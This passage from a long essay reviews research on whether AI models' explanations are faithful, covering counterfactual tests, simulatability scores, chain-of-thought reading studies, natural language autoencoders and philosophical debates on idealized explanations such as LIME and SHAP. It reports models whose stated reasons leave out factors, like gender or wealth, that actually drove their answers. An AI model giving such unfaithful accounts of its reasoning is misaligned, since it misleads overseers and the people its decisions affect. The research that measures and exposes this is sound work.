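In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed a test that needs no hint. They inserted a random word into the input, and if the answer changed, they checked whether the new explanation mentioned the word. Siegel and colleagues noticed that a model could get a perfect score on this test by repeating its whole input as its explanation. They therefore calculated the correlation between how far each inserted word shifted the model's answer and whether the explanation mentioned it.

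The two tests gave very different results for Llama 2 70B, the largest model tested. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, its explanations left out only 24% of the inserted words that had changed its answer, the best result on any of the three tasks. But the correlation was 0.08, because the explanations repeated much of the input and mentioned unimportant words nearly as often as important ones. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the explanations left out 29% of the words that had changed its answer, but the correlation was 0.41.

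A model's decision may depend on more than a single word. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

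Matton and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a measure called causal concept faithfulness. A concept is a piece of information in the question, such as the candidates' ages. Each concept gets two scores, and the measure is the correlation between them:

causal effect = average difference between the model's answers to the original question and its answers when the concept changes

implied effect = share of the model's explanations which imply that the concept influenced the answer

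faithfulness = correlation between the causal effects and the implied effects of all the concepts in a question

The difference in the first line is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the model's probability of giving each answer is the same before and after the change.

For example, suppose a language model scores the refused applicant as the first bank's model does, and we measure effects in points instead of divergences. Removing her missed payments lowers the score by 50, removing her high debt lowers it by 30, and changing her time in the job has no effect. The model writes many letters about her case. All of them mention the missed payments, 20% mention the debt and 90% mention her job. The correlation between the effects (50, 30, 0) and the mentions (1, 0.2, 0.9) is exactly zero, even though every letter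 mentions the most important cause.

For real questions, another language model, GPT-4o, listed the concepts in each question and rewrote it with one concept changed or removed. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version. Because 50 answers alone would give noisy estimates, they used a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts. They tested three models, since replaced by newer ones, on 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams.

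| Model | Faithfulness, social bias | Faithfulness, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The margins of error are so wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 on social bias) that the ranking of the models means little. The results for individual concepts are more useful. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that it couldn't tell. In its explanations it cited what the two men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answer (0.03), and never mentioned their wealth, which had a large effect (0.64). When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. It had apparently learned to be careful when a question mentioned social status.

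GPT-3.5's explanations left out this kind of caution less often but left out social bias more often. Matton and colleagues note that its errors may be more harmful, even though its score was the highest. A lender choosing between two models would need to know which causes their explanations leave out, as well as how many. The score also doesn't measure whether an explanation gets the direction of an effect right. A letter saying that high debt had helped the applicant would get the same credit for mentioning debt as one saying it had hurt her.

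### Predicting a model from its own explanation

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanations help another model predict its answers. They tested 18 models that were current in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, along with smaller models that anyone can download. Each model answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave, and explained its answers. A second model, the predictor, saw a question and the first model's answer, then predicted how the first model would answer a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it.

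The different question is a counterfactual. For six of the seven datasets, the researchers kept it realistic by finding another record that differed from the original in at most two features, instead of editing one. When they tried Matton and colleagues' method on the breast cancer data, it produced a record of a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after the age of 40. The seventh dataset consisted of program-generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, and the researchers averaged the results over five predictors.

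Their measure is normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%. The predictor got 30% of cases wrong without them, so the gain of 9 percentage points is 9/30 of the possible improvement, and the NSG is 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

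Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 37%. The last column of the table shows the share of cases the researchers call highly misleading, in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
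| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models explained themselves badly, but above a modest size, larger models were not clearly better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest score, 36.5%. The subject mattered more than model size. The average NSG was 43% for diabetes and 6% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse.

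In one dilemma, a car with failed brakes can either hit a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose the barrier, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. When the researchers put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same reversal. Since each model answered each question only once, a model with no real preference could have reversed its choice by chance, but even then it wasn't following the principle it gave as its reason.

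The figures of 5% to 15% for highly misleading explanations may include cases that were just hard to predict, because an explanation could count as highly misleading even if no predictor was right before reading it. A model that answers inconsistently also can't be perfectly predictable, however honest its explanations are. The researchers estimated that inconsistency limited Qwen 3 32B to an NSG of 78%, but its actual NSG was 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

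### Is predictive value the same as faithfulness?

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model on related inputs. That is a reasonable test of whether an explanation describes the model's behaviour accurately, but it can't show whether the explanation describes the process accurately. The bank's points model and its eight-row table always give the same scores, so a letter describing the addition of points would let a reader predict both perfectly, even though the table doesn't add points.

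Self-explanations might help a predictor only because any sensible explanation does, whichever model writes it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Gemini 3 instead of GPT-5, for example). The second model had no access to the original model's computation. For the GPT-5 models, self-explanations gave an NSG of 35.9%, compared with 31.7% for the replacements. In the other families, the advantage of self-explanations was smaller, between 1.7 and 3.0 percentage points.

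This advantage is reliable, and the researchers take it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a recently hired employee with a low salary would leave her company. GPT-5.2 explained this mainly by her short time there, while Claude emphasised that her pay and position were low for her age and education. When the researchers gave her more years at the company and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude didn't. All five predictors got both answers right when they saw each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

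But the comparison also shows that explanations from a writer with no access to the GPT-5 models produced nearly nine-tenths of the gain for those models. Part of the reason may be that predictors without an explanation too often expected a small change in the question to change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, compared with 12% to 20% when they had an explanation. A paragraph defending the original answer might reduce these errors even if it misdescribed how the model had reached that answer.

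An accurate explanation can also have no predictive value. If the bank's letter correctly cites missed payments and debt, but every test case changes only the applicant's time in her job, the letter won't help a predictor who already expected no change. So NSG measures how much an explanation adds to what a particular predictor knows, on a particular set of questions. That may be more useful to an applicant than a pure measure of accuracy, but it shouldn't replace such a measure for an engineer who needs to know how the model works.

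Developers have not settled on either kind of test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness results. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some results, but they measure and report faithfulness differently. The paper suggests that Mayne and colleagues' work could help compare models from different companies. Others propose judging self-explanations by the actions those explanations support.

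### Can a model stand in for a human reader?

All five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models, which may not use explanations as people do. Even among these models, explanations raised the accuracy of the three weaker ones by 11 or 12 percentage points but that of the two stronger ones by only about 5, because the stronger ones already predicted well without help.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested people as well as models. Its 28 participants read yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered, and predicted its answers to related questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models that did the same kind of task gained far more, about 31 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger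 one. (Unlike the people, the models could decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from guessing more often.)

On the questions both had answered, the model's prediction matched the person's about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guesses would match 50% of the time. A model that agrees with people so little can't be used to find out what people would learn from a particular explanation.

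The participants' comments help explain why they gained so little. They did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the new question, and worse when it offered a convincing detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One participant predicted correctly at first, then read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others, inferred that the model would call police work dangerous, and switched to the wrong answer.

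The study was small and GPT-4 is now an old model, so people might gain more from a newer model's explanations. Tests with model predictors can't establish that, but they are practical to run on thousands of cases, and a self-explanation that doesn't help any of five predictors is unlikely to help an applicant. If it does help the predictors, a developer still has to test it on people.

### Reading a chain of thought as a story

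When people read a story, they assume that what comes earlier leads to what comes later. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether this assumption holds for a chain of thought. They took the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, had written for 15 school maths problems. To test what a sentence depended on, they deleted one of the sentences before it, kept the rest, and had the model write it again. If the new version had a different meaning, the original had depended on the deleted sentence. The models always chose the most likely next word, so chance could not have caused the change.

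The researchers then gave 50 multiple-choice questions to 80 people with university degrees. Each question showed the maths problem, the reasoning so far and a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion would change the target. A hint showed how the target would begin without that sentence.

Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Those who spent longer on a question or knew more about AI did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% on Qwen 3's. Because 21% is below chance, something in Qwen 3's text probably led people to the wrong sentence.

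In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began to write about what it should find first. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, is a natural choice but wrong, because the model could still read the distance in the problem itself if that sentence was missing.

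This example shows what people get wrong, but also how narrow the test is. People look for the source of the information, while the test measures what made the model write that sentence at that point. Without the remark, the model might well have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later and reached the same total. A reader who traced the 60 metres to the restatement would be wrong about what led to the wording of the next sentence, but not necessarily about how the model solved the problem. Deleting a sentence from the middle can also leave a text that the model would never have written, a problem similar to the one with deleting pixels. Levy and colleagues have good evidence that people can't tell from the text which earlier sentences led to a later one, but less evidence that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

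Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step on the final answer and didn't delete anything. They stopped a model at some point in its reasoning, had it finish 50 times, and counted how often it arrived at its original answer. They then repeated this with the next step included:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, with the step) − P(same final answer, before the step)

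While working on a geometry problem, a model remarked that there might be an error in the problem setup, which made no difference to the probability of the original answer. A later remark, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, raised that probability from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to find a wrong sign. A careful reader might have guessed that the more specific remark mattered more, but when Du and colleagues asked capable language models to pick out the important steps, they did only somewhat better than a simple baseline and much worse than the best possible score. Training a model to pick out these steps helped a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one.

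An answer may depend on a step even if that step has low importance. For example, if a model would add the same two numbers however it continued, writing out the addition doesn't change the probability of the answer. Du and colleagues also found that larger models were more often likely to succeed from the first step on, and concluded that these problems were effectively solved before the reasoning began. This doesn't follow, because a model can be likely to succeed and still need the reasoning, just as a student who always gets long division right on paper still needs to write it out.

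So a chain of thought can contain the work that leads to an answer and still mislead someone who reads it as an account of how the model reached that answer. The bank's auditor, for example, might find a sensible paragraph about debt in the model's reasoning and assume the decision depended on it. To check, she would have to change the paragraph and run the model again.

### Words that identify a state without explaining it

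Instead of relying on what a model writes about itself, researchers can try to translate its internal activity into words. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders for this purpose. These start from an activation, a list of numbers that represents the state of the computation at one point in the network. One copy of the language model, the verbalizer, turns the activation into a short English description. Another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer when the new numbers are close to the old ones. The usual measure of success is:

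share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstructions) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

For three Claude models, the share was about 0.6 to 0.8, which is impressive for a few fragments of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that this doesn't prove the descriptions accurate. A description only has to pick out the right activation, which it can do without correctly explaining what the activation does.

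Suppose the verbalizer describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about the words to recover the original numbers. If so, it would recover them just as well if the claim about softening bad news were missing or false. The verbalizer is penalized for a false claim only if the claim's wording moves the reconstruction away from the original.

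A true description of a model's activity may explain nothing. When a model works out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its activity represents Texas before it answers "Austin". "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, and the paper describes a hypothetical reconstructor that recovers the same numbers from either phrase. Only the first phrase would help a reader see how the model got from Dallas to Austin. In earlier work, Anthropic's researchers confirmed the role of Texas by replacing the model's representation of it with one of California, which made the model answer "Sacramento".

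Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made similar checks. In one, a description indicated that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed the model's activity from each version of the description, and used the difference to alter that activity. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description was right about the plan, but the evidence comes from the intervention, not the quality of the reconstruction. The researchers also found that the verbalizer invented details at about the same rate throughout training. If better reconstruction required truer descriptions, one would expect that rate to fall.

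They advise users to look for recurring themes in the descriptions and to confirm them by other means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* replies that such confirmation is hardest where people most want it, for example when they ask whether a model believes it is being tested. Researchers can make a test more realistic and see whether the descriptions change, but a state that only reflected how artificial the prompt looked would change in the same way.

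The objection is right about what reconstruction can prove, but the descriptions can still suggest ideas to test. The paper suggests printing the description of a state separately from any claim about what the state does, and labelling that claim a hypothesis until someone has intervened to check it. Readers could then tell that the sentence about softening bad news was still a guess, however natural it sounded.

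## Whether an inaccurate explanation can give understanding

Many explanations of AI models come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original, and its makers expect it to get some cases wrong. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a simple model that explains a black box worth keeping "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time and users can't tell when, they have little reason to trust any of it.

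For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises using a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. US courts use a proprietary tool called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three rules based only on age and number of past crimes are as accurate. Her advice is hard to fault when a simple model is as accurate as a complex one.

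Her argument about error applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. It applies to a decision tree that imitates a neural network, and to LIME's weighted sums, because these make predictions of their own. It doesn't apply to "You would have got the loan if your debt had been lower", which is incomplete but true of the first bank's model and doesn't replace it.

### The rationalization objection

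To rationalize a decision is to give good-sounding reasons for it that were not the real ones. Some critics think that explanations from a second model do only this, and that they leave people with what Babic and colleagues called "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, names this the rationalization objection and reconstructs it as follows:

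1. The explaining model does not compute the same function as the original.
2. It is not perfectly faithful to the original, so it sometimes makes different predictions.
3. An explanation with both these faults probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.
4. So such explanations don't give a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises. LIME fits a weighted sum of a few inputs, while a neural network computes something far more complicated. He rejects the third, because scientists explain things all the time with models that have both faults.

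### Models that are false on purpose

An idealization is a deliberate distortion in a model or theory that helps people grasp what matters. The standard example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T its temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and did not attract one another. Real molecules do both, and the van der Waals equation corrects for this:

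(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

In the corrected equation, a allows for the attraction between molecules and b for the room they take up. For 44 grams of carbon dioxide at 27°C, the ideal gas law gives a pressure only 0.4% higher than the corrected equation does in a 25-litre container, but 25% higher in a half-litre one. Physicists know roughly where the ideal gas law stops working. Within those limits, it gives good answers and shows that the forces between molecules hardly matter.

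Sullivan gives the map of the London Underground as an everyday example. It shows winding tunnels as straight lines, so it puts tunnels where there are none as well as leaving out detail. This doesn't hinder a passenger working out where to change trains, but it could badly mislead someone deciding whether to walk between two stations.

Some convenient falsehoods do not give understanding. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution which assumed, to save computation, that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km. The model let nitrogen from farms travel much further, so it overstated farms' share of the pollution. The 5 km limit was later removed.

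### Whether understanding requires truth

Philosophers mostly agree that idealized models help scientists understand things, but disagree about how inaccurate a model can be and still give understanding. According to Michael Strevens, a good idealization distorts only factors that make no difference to what we are explaining. For example, setting the forces between molecules to zero in the ideal gas law indicates that they are irrelevant. Strevens requires everything the model implies about the factors that do make a difference to be true.

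Angela Potochnik is more permissive. Fleisher uses her example of vampire bats, which feed blood to other bats that have failed to find any. Biologists explain this with a model in which two bats meet repeatedly and each does better in the long run by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, although finite population size and sexual reproduction both affect which traits spread in real populations. Potochnik thinks the model has to distort these real causes, because otherwise their effects would hide the effect of returning favours.

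Catherine Elgin calls idealizations "felicitous falsehoods" and asks only that a model be "true enough" for its purpose. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes Kareem Khalifa and Jonathan Kvanvig as holding the opposing view, that a model gives genuine understanding only if it represents its subject mostly truthfully. Páez sides with Elgin.

This dispute affects how we should judge only some explanations of AI. Khalifa and Elgin could both say that a student who knows the gas law and its limits understands how gases behave. Khalifa could credit that understanding to the student's many true beliefs about gases, and Elgin could credit it to the gas model as a whole. None of these philosophers would accept an explanation that cites an invented cause, such as the applicant's time in her job, but they would disagree about one that omits a real cause to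 make another easier to see.

### LIME as an idealized model

Fleisher argues that LIME's distortions help people in the same ways as distortions in science do. They keep the explanation short enough to follow. They also show which inputs hardly matter by giving them a weight of exactly zero, just as the gas law treats the forces between molecules as zero. And because LIME gives most weight to cases close to the one it explains, it focuses on small changes. For example, LIME would show an applicant's existing loans as unimportant if only an enormous change in them would affect the decision. Fleisher thinks this helps the applicant, because she is more likely to manage a small change in her income.

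Fleisher doesn't count every simple falsehood as an idealization, since the model containing it also has to fit the evidence and predict well. Sceptics may ask how we can know that an explanation of a black box isn't just a good story. Fleisher answers that scientists who study bats or the climate face the same difficulty. People who explain AI models are arguably better off, because they can run a model on as many altered inputs as they like, while biologists can't rerun the evolution of bats.

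This reply defeats the third premise, because an explanation that works differently from the original model and makes some errors may still give understanding. But the reply doesn't establish that LIME gives understanding of any particular decision, and Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare at present. He mentions that LIME and SHAP can pick different inputs as the most important for the same output. LIME's audience may also be less able to recognize a simplification. An applicant who sees a zero beside "existing loans" will probably believe it, whereas a physicist who sees the forces between molecules set to zero knows that this is false and why it is there.

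Páez discusses short rule lists and decision trees that imitate a whole AI model, and doubts that such simple models are idealizations in Strevens's sense. A factor either makes a difference or it doesn't, but researchers can usually find many equally accurate simple models that rely on different inputs. He therefore thinks the value of these models lies in what people can do with them, in line with his pragmatic account of understanding.

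I think the fact that many imitations can be equally accurate shows only that matching a model's outputs is a weak test. If late fees nearly always accompany missed payments, a decision tree that uses the payments and one that uses the fees would match a bank's decisions equally well. The bank can still find out which tree is right by changing only one of the two records and running its model again.

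### A test for telling idealization from deception

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what LIME is meant to do, but not whether it does it. The table shows her five-part test applied to the ideal gas law.

| Part | Question | Ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the model or explanation for? | Understanding how gases behave |
| Practice | What kind of distortion does it use, and what justifies it? | Distorting only what makes no difference |
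| Ideals | Which values govern that practice? | Simplicity, and isolating what makes a difference |
| Rules | How can someone check that it lives up to them? | Deriving the gas's behaviour from the simplified law |
| What the user sees | Does the audience know its purpose and limits? | Physicists know where the law fails |

An idealization succeeds if it passes each part and the parts fit together. The rules are where Sullivan thinks AI researchers have the most work to do, and she suggests three candidates. Below, b is the original model, e is the explaining model and X is the full set of inputs:

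map: b(x) = e(x) for every case x

elimination: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant

prob: P(the chosen rule holds for x) > t

The map rule requires the two models to give the same output in every case. The elimination rule requires the original model's decision to stay the same when any of the supposedly irrelevant inputs are removed. The prob rule relaxes either rule by requiring it to hold only with a probability above a threshold t.

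Testing sufficiency means deleting all the uncited inputs at once. Elimination is stricter because it also covers deleting only some of them. With 20 supposedly irrelevant inputs, there are more than a million combinations to try, so researchers would have to test a sample.

Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP are at serious risk of failing. She cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the original model and LIME often did worse, which breaks the map rule. She knew of no experiment on elimination, but other researchers had hidden a model's most important input from both methods.

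Her conclusion rests on other people's results and on the working assumption that these methods aim to meet Strevens's strict standard. She grants that another standard might suit AI better, and that a probabilistic rule could be good enough for an engineer looking for bugs. A deliberate attack shows that someone can fool a method, but it doesn't measure how often the method goes wrong in ordinary use. As a remedy, she considers using several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use incompatible models of the chemical bond. But this may confuse people, so it would probably suit engineers better than applicants.

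Counterfactual explanations fail in a different way, when the wrong ones are selected. Their defenders point out that they can't be false, because they come from running the original model. Sullivan replies that someone still has to select a few out of many, and the right selection depends on the purpose. If the purpose is recourse, or telling people how they can reverse a decision, the selection has to leave out counterfactuals that depend on things those people cannot change.

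Suppose a lender refuses anyone who scores 50 or more, and an older applicant scores 55. Everyone starts with 10 points, his age adds 35 and his debt adds 10. The lender tells him that with less debt he would have got the loan. This is true, since he would have scored 45 without the points for debt, and it passes the test as advice. But if the lender presents the same sentence as the reason for the refusal, he will think that his debt was the problem, when his age added more than three times as many points. Sullivan would allow lenders to leave out the main cause, as long as they make clear that they are giving advice.

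A counterfactual can fail even as advice if it ignores how facts about a person depend on each other. A model might approve a loan applicant if her salary were higher and nothing else changed. But if she can get that salary only by changing employers, she will also be new to her job, which may lower her chance of approval.

### Two simplifications of the first bank's model

The first bank could send applicants a letter saying that it refuses people who have both missed payments and high debt, and nobody else. This misdescribes the model, which adds up points and gives one approved applicant 40 and another 10. But the rule matches the bank's decision for all eight possible applicants, and removing the only input the rule ignores, time in the job, never changes a decision. If the purpose is to understand who gets a loan, and the letter mentions that the real model uses scores, this simplification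 passes every part of Sullivan's test. It would fail for an engineer who wanted to predict the scores.

Suppose the bank's letter presents the applicant's SHAP scores, 40 for missed payments and 20 for debt, as the number of points each problem added to her score. She subtracts 20 from her score of 70, gets 50, and wrongly concludes that the bank would still refuse her the loan if she cleared her debt.

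The letter uses averages to answer a question about a single change, so it leaves out the interaction that decides her case. A rule that sets a minimum probability of being right wouldn't protect her either. Used as a formula, the scores get three quarters of the decisions right, enough to pass a 70% threshold, but the formula would be wrong about her if she cleared her debt.

### Good predictions from the wrong reason

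Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends inaccurate explanations on other grounds. He argues that when people want to judge whether a decision was justified, an explanation often only has to be brief and predict the system's behaviour well. It need not describe faithfully how the network computes. We ask no more of human beings. When a council bans tall buildings, we want to know the two or three considerations that mattered to most of its members, not what happened in their brains. Similarly, if we learn that a model called an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture, we can reject that reason without knowing anything about the network's layers.

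He allows for exceptions. Engineers who have to repair a system need a deeper account, and people faced with a correlation that nobody can make sense of may need one too.

Zerilli is right about the snow, but an explanation must do more than predict well. Rudin describes models that predict re-arrest from age and criminal record, without using race. Because age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data, a second model could predict the outputs fairly accurately with a rule such as "this person is black". That rule would misdescribe what the original model uses. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS of depending on race, although the tool is secret and she says only that it may not depend on race.

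Zerilli answers that such an explanation would be "in some measure misleading" but still valuable, because it would reflect a real connection between race and the inputs. That connection is a fact about the population, however, and his own argument requires more. He says that to call an action justified, we must know that the cited factors were "in fact operative". He relies on prediction to establish this, but prediction can't do so when two factors nearly always occur together.

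The reverse case, in which the model does use race but the explanation cites criminal record, is worse. The explanation might predict the model's outputs just as well, and a judge would then approve decisions that she ought to reject. Asking whether the reason sounds sensible wouldn't help her, because a plausible reason can be false. Fleisher, who defends idealized explanations, also rejects false reasons of this kind. He writes that if a bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income, "it had better be true".

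Most of Zerilli's view would stand if an explanation had to be right about which inputs the decision depended on. Someone with access to the model can test this by changing the recorded race and leaving age and criminal record as they are. If the output never changes, the model doesn't use race as an input. This test checks only the model's behaviour, so an explanation could pass without describing the network's computation.

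*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) also makes the comparison with people, citing studies where experts' attention did not match the reasons they gave. Oh argues that we trust experts anyway because they are reliable. But a surgeon's good record is a reason to trust her diagnoses, not her account of how she reached them. Oh's standard is stricter than the comparison suggests, since it requires explanations to be true within stated limits and researchers to have checked them by experiment. The rule about missed payments and debt would meet that standard.

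### From the model to the world

People often want an explanation to teach them about what the model predicts. Zerilli mentions a system that linked asthma to recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat pneumonia more aggressively in patients with asthma. "The model predicted a lower risk because the patient has asthma" could be a perfectly faithful explanation of such a system, but a hospital that took it to mean that asthma protects people might send the wrong patients home. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that using explanation methods in fields such as healthcare and climate science invites causal interpretations, even though by default these methods explain only the model.

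One might hope that better models and more faithful explanations would close this gap. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that they would not. They write the relation as a chain, where f is the real process, h the model trained to predict it and g the explanation of the model:

f ← h ← g

Scientists test whether the model is reliable by comparing its predictions with what really happens, and they test whether the explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither test involves comparing how the model works with how the real process works.

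Oh and Jin develop this through three cases. The first comes from a real study, in which researchers trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest x-rays. Heat maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an image. The maps were faithful, since swapping a marker between two images changed the output far more than swapping a random patch did. But the markers were informative only because the positive and negative x-rays came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease. To tell them apart, researchers had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

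Next, suppose that sick patients lie differently from healthy ones in every hospital where anyone can test. A model that uses their position will then make the same predictions as a model that uses signs of the disease, so further testing can't distinguish the two. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one could, but to get one, researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that photographs everyone in the same position. Either step requires knowledge of the disease that the model didn't supply. A faithful explanation is still valuable here because it shows which feature the model uses, but it can't show that position isn't a symptom.

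The last case is a model that agrees with the real process for every possible input. Another model could give all the same outputs but compute them differently, as the bank's eight-row table does. A faithful account of how either model works might therefore not describe the real mechanism, and a scientist whose account did describe it would be right only by luck.

This warning is convincing about mechanisms, but less so about counterfactuals, which Oh and Jin also count as part of a process's structure. For counterfactuals, it depends on what "agrees for every input" means. If the model correctly predicts what would happen when someone changes an input, then a faithful counterfactual explanation of the model is also true of the world. If it only predicts which outcomes go with which observed inputs, the explanation may be false of the world. For example, a model could predict perfectly how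 well asthma patients recover under present treatment but be quite wrong about what would happen if doctors treated them like other patients. Ordinary training data usually supports only the second kind of prediction, so the warning holds in most practical cases.

Oh and Jin conclude that a faithful explanation of a reliable model can suggest how something might work, and that even this takes background knowledge or a way to test the idea. If scientists built known causes into the model, a faithful explanation would include real causes, but only the ones they had put there. Fleisher's defence of LIME doesn't affect this argument, because a successful idealization of an AI model gives understanding of that model.

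### Whether counterfactuals mislead people about causes

Scientists may know better than to confuse a model with the world, but other people might not. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to imagine advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. One group only gave their opinions. Another group learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted at least £30,000.

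For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend it to Tom to raise his salary. The group that read counterfactuals recommended the factors significantly more strongly than the other two groups. But their expectation that people with these factors earn more was not significantly stronger than that of the group that saw only the prediction. So the counterfactuals seem to have changed what people thought would cause a higher salary, not just what they thought would predict one. The counterfactuals made no significant difference for the degree or for the choice between public and private sector, which people already thought worth recommending.

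In a second experiment, with 271 people, half also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor associated with higher pay doesn't necessarily cause it. Among those who didn't read the note, counterfactuals again led to stronger recommendations. The note weakened this effect, and there was no statistically significant difference between the recommendations of people who read both the note and the counterfactuals and those of people who had seen only a prediction.

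The effect was small. It explained about 3% of the variation in the first experiment, which had too few participants to be reliable on its own, but the second experiment makes the effect more credible. The experiments didn't use a real AI system, and the researchers wrote the counterfactuals so that each factor alone would reverse the prediction. Someone who reads that an office plant would have changed the result, and is immediately asked whether Tom should buy one, may take the sentence as a hint about how to answer. The experiments are therefore better evidence that counterfactuals influence people's advice than that they change lasting beliefs about causes. Tešić and Hahn expect the effect to be at least as large on subjects that people know less about, but they didn't test this.

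How much the confusion matters depends on what the person wants. The loan applicant wants a different decision from the bank. If clearing her debt changes the model's output, she gets the loan, whether or not debt makes people default. Tom wants a higher salary, and a higher prediction doesn't help him. Medical advice is like Tom's case. Páez describes a decision tree that imitates a model of diabetes risk. He suggests that patients could use it to change their habits, although he adds that such trees don't supply the missing information about causes. A patient who changes a habit that is correlated with diabetes but doesn't cause it will get a better score and still be just as likely to develop the disease.

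## What different users and the law require of an explanation

The refused applicant wants the bank to reach a different decision, but other people use explanations of the same model for other purposes. An error that hardly matters to one user can badly mislead another.
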